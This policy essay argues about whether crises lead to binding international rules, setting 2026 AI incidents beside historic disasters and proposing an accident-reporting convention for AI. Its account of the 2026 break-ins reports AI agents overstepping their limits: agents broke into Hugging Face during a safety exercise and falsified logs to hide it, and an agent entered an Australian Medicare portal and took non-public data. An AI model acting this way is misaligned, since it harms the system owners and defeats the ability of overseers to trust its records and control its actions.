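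Even a world war may not be enough to produce a strong institution. The League of Nations, created after the First World War, had weaker powers than the UN, and the US Senate still refused to let the country join. In July 1945 the Senate approved the UN Charter by 89 votes to 2. So Ord's best example, the UN, is one of two attempts after comparable disasters, and the other failed. The table also makes his claim look stronger than it is, because all four crises in it ended in some agreement. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk produced no new rules, since the Soviet government hid its cause.

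### The AI break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 governments had a warning in which nobody died. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs OpenAI's breach of an Australian government site from emails that a minister released to parliament. On 19 June, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took data that weren't public. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company told Australia only on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by writing to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message about a day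 and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the government doesn't believe the agent saw personal data.

The Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident within three days, but only after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. A break-in by an AI agent leaves no comparable trace for other countries to detect, so the victim may depend on the developer to discover the break-in and report it. A duty to warn is therefore more valuable for AI than it was for reactors.

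Governments reacted quickly, but mostly with promises.

| Response | Time after OpenAI's disclosure | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A bill in the US Congress giving officials power to shut down AI systems | 2 days | In committee |
| Finnish and Norwegian leaders' call for an international institution | 9 weeks | 32 states have signed, without binding themselves |
| US–China incident channel | 9 weeks | Agreed in principle; no sign that it has opened |
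| White House Accord | 10 weeks | Voluntary |
| Australia's plan for an AI safety regulator | 16 weeks | Legislation expected in 2027 |
| Barbados summit | 18 weeks | A political appeal |

Australia has gone further towards binding rules than any other government in this table. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator, compulsory reporting of security breaches, and independent evaluation of the most advanced models. AP's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026) describes legislated standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. Albanese also accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review only asks officials to consider reporting requirements and sets no start date.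 OpenAI has apologised and said it would support compulsory disclosure. It also said it had reported a later intrusion, into a New South Wales government site, within 48 hours. This prompt reporting, which no law required, may be the most useful change so far.

By early December, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, none of these responses had created a binding duty. Five months after Chernobyl, governments had adopted two treaties. Some conditions were just as good this time, because OpenAI admitted what its agents had done and Australia blamed a company, not the American government or a rival. But no agreed text was ready, and the leading AI power didn't want one. When the White House announced its Accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’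 executive order and industry accord*).

American voters may change that. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll from the November elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But the poll combined the two issues, and a voter angry about a data centre next door may not care about rogue agents. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the new Congress is likely to struggle because legislation moves much more slowly than the technology.

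### How a crisis can make things worse

Blame can stop governments from cooperating even when cooperation requires no sacrifice. In March 2020 António Guterres called for a worldwide ceasefire so that countries could fight Covid-19. The Security Council took more than three months to endorse it, largely because Washington and Beijing couldn't agree on whether to mention the WHO. Cooperation would be much harder after an outbreak of an engineered pathogen of uncertain origin, since each government might suspect the other of an attack.

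Crises also give governments and companies reasons for secrecy. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, the United States, Britain and the European Union restricted travel from southern Africa within days. That gives the next government to find a dangerous variant a reason to delay reporting it. Companies and their victims have similar reasons. The Australian emails show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready to.

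Governments can also grant powers too hastily. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Security Council ordered every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. This order, Resolution 1373, is probably the best evidence for Ord's claim, because it was fast, global and binding, and would have been hard to imagine a month earlier. But the Council didn't define terrorism, and some governments used the broad laws that followed against their political opponents. The health regulations took longer to revise, and *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* describes how states brought in human rights, which the 1969 version had neglected.

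Rules written in haste can also fail to cover the problem they were meant to address. The American shutdown bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or stop their most powerful systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill apparently would not have covered the event that prompted it.

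### Preparing for the next one

Good preparation would make warnings more likely to lead to something useful. In the example above, if half of warnings produced a strong institution instead of a tenth, the chance of the catastrophe coming first would fall from about 27% to about 7%.

Governments need a text they can adopt quickly, investigators whose findings rival countries will accept, and offices that answer at any hour. The International Health Regulations require such offices for disease, but Australia lacked one for AI. Any emergency powers should have an end date, so that governments have to justify them again once the panic has passed.

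Several groups are doing parts of this. The UN's scientific panel on AI published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is a start on shared fact-finding. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty on superintelligence, and Trager has proposed a standards body. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a framework for making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Day (2024), at the UN's university, argued in *The Summit of the Future is a Chance* that governments should use that year's summit to "human proof" global governance, but the summit dropped the emergency platforms.

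None of these is an accident convention for AI, although the 1986 text would be easy to adapt. A country would have to warn others when an AI system under its jurisdiction had entered, or might enter, their networks, and give the time, the systems affected and the likely cause. It wouldn't have to reveal how the model works. Military systems would probably fall outside the duty, as nuclear weapons did. That would be a serious gap, but it might be necessary to get Washington and Beijing to sign. Australia is well placed to propose such a text, since it has been a victim, is an American ally, and will be writing its own reporting rules in 2027.
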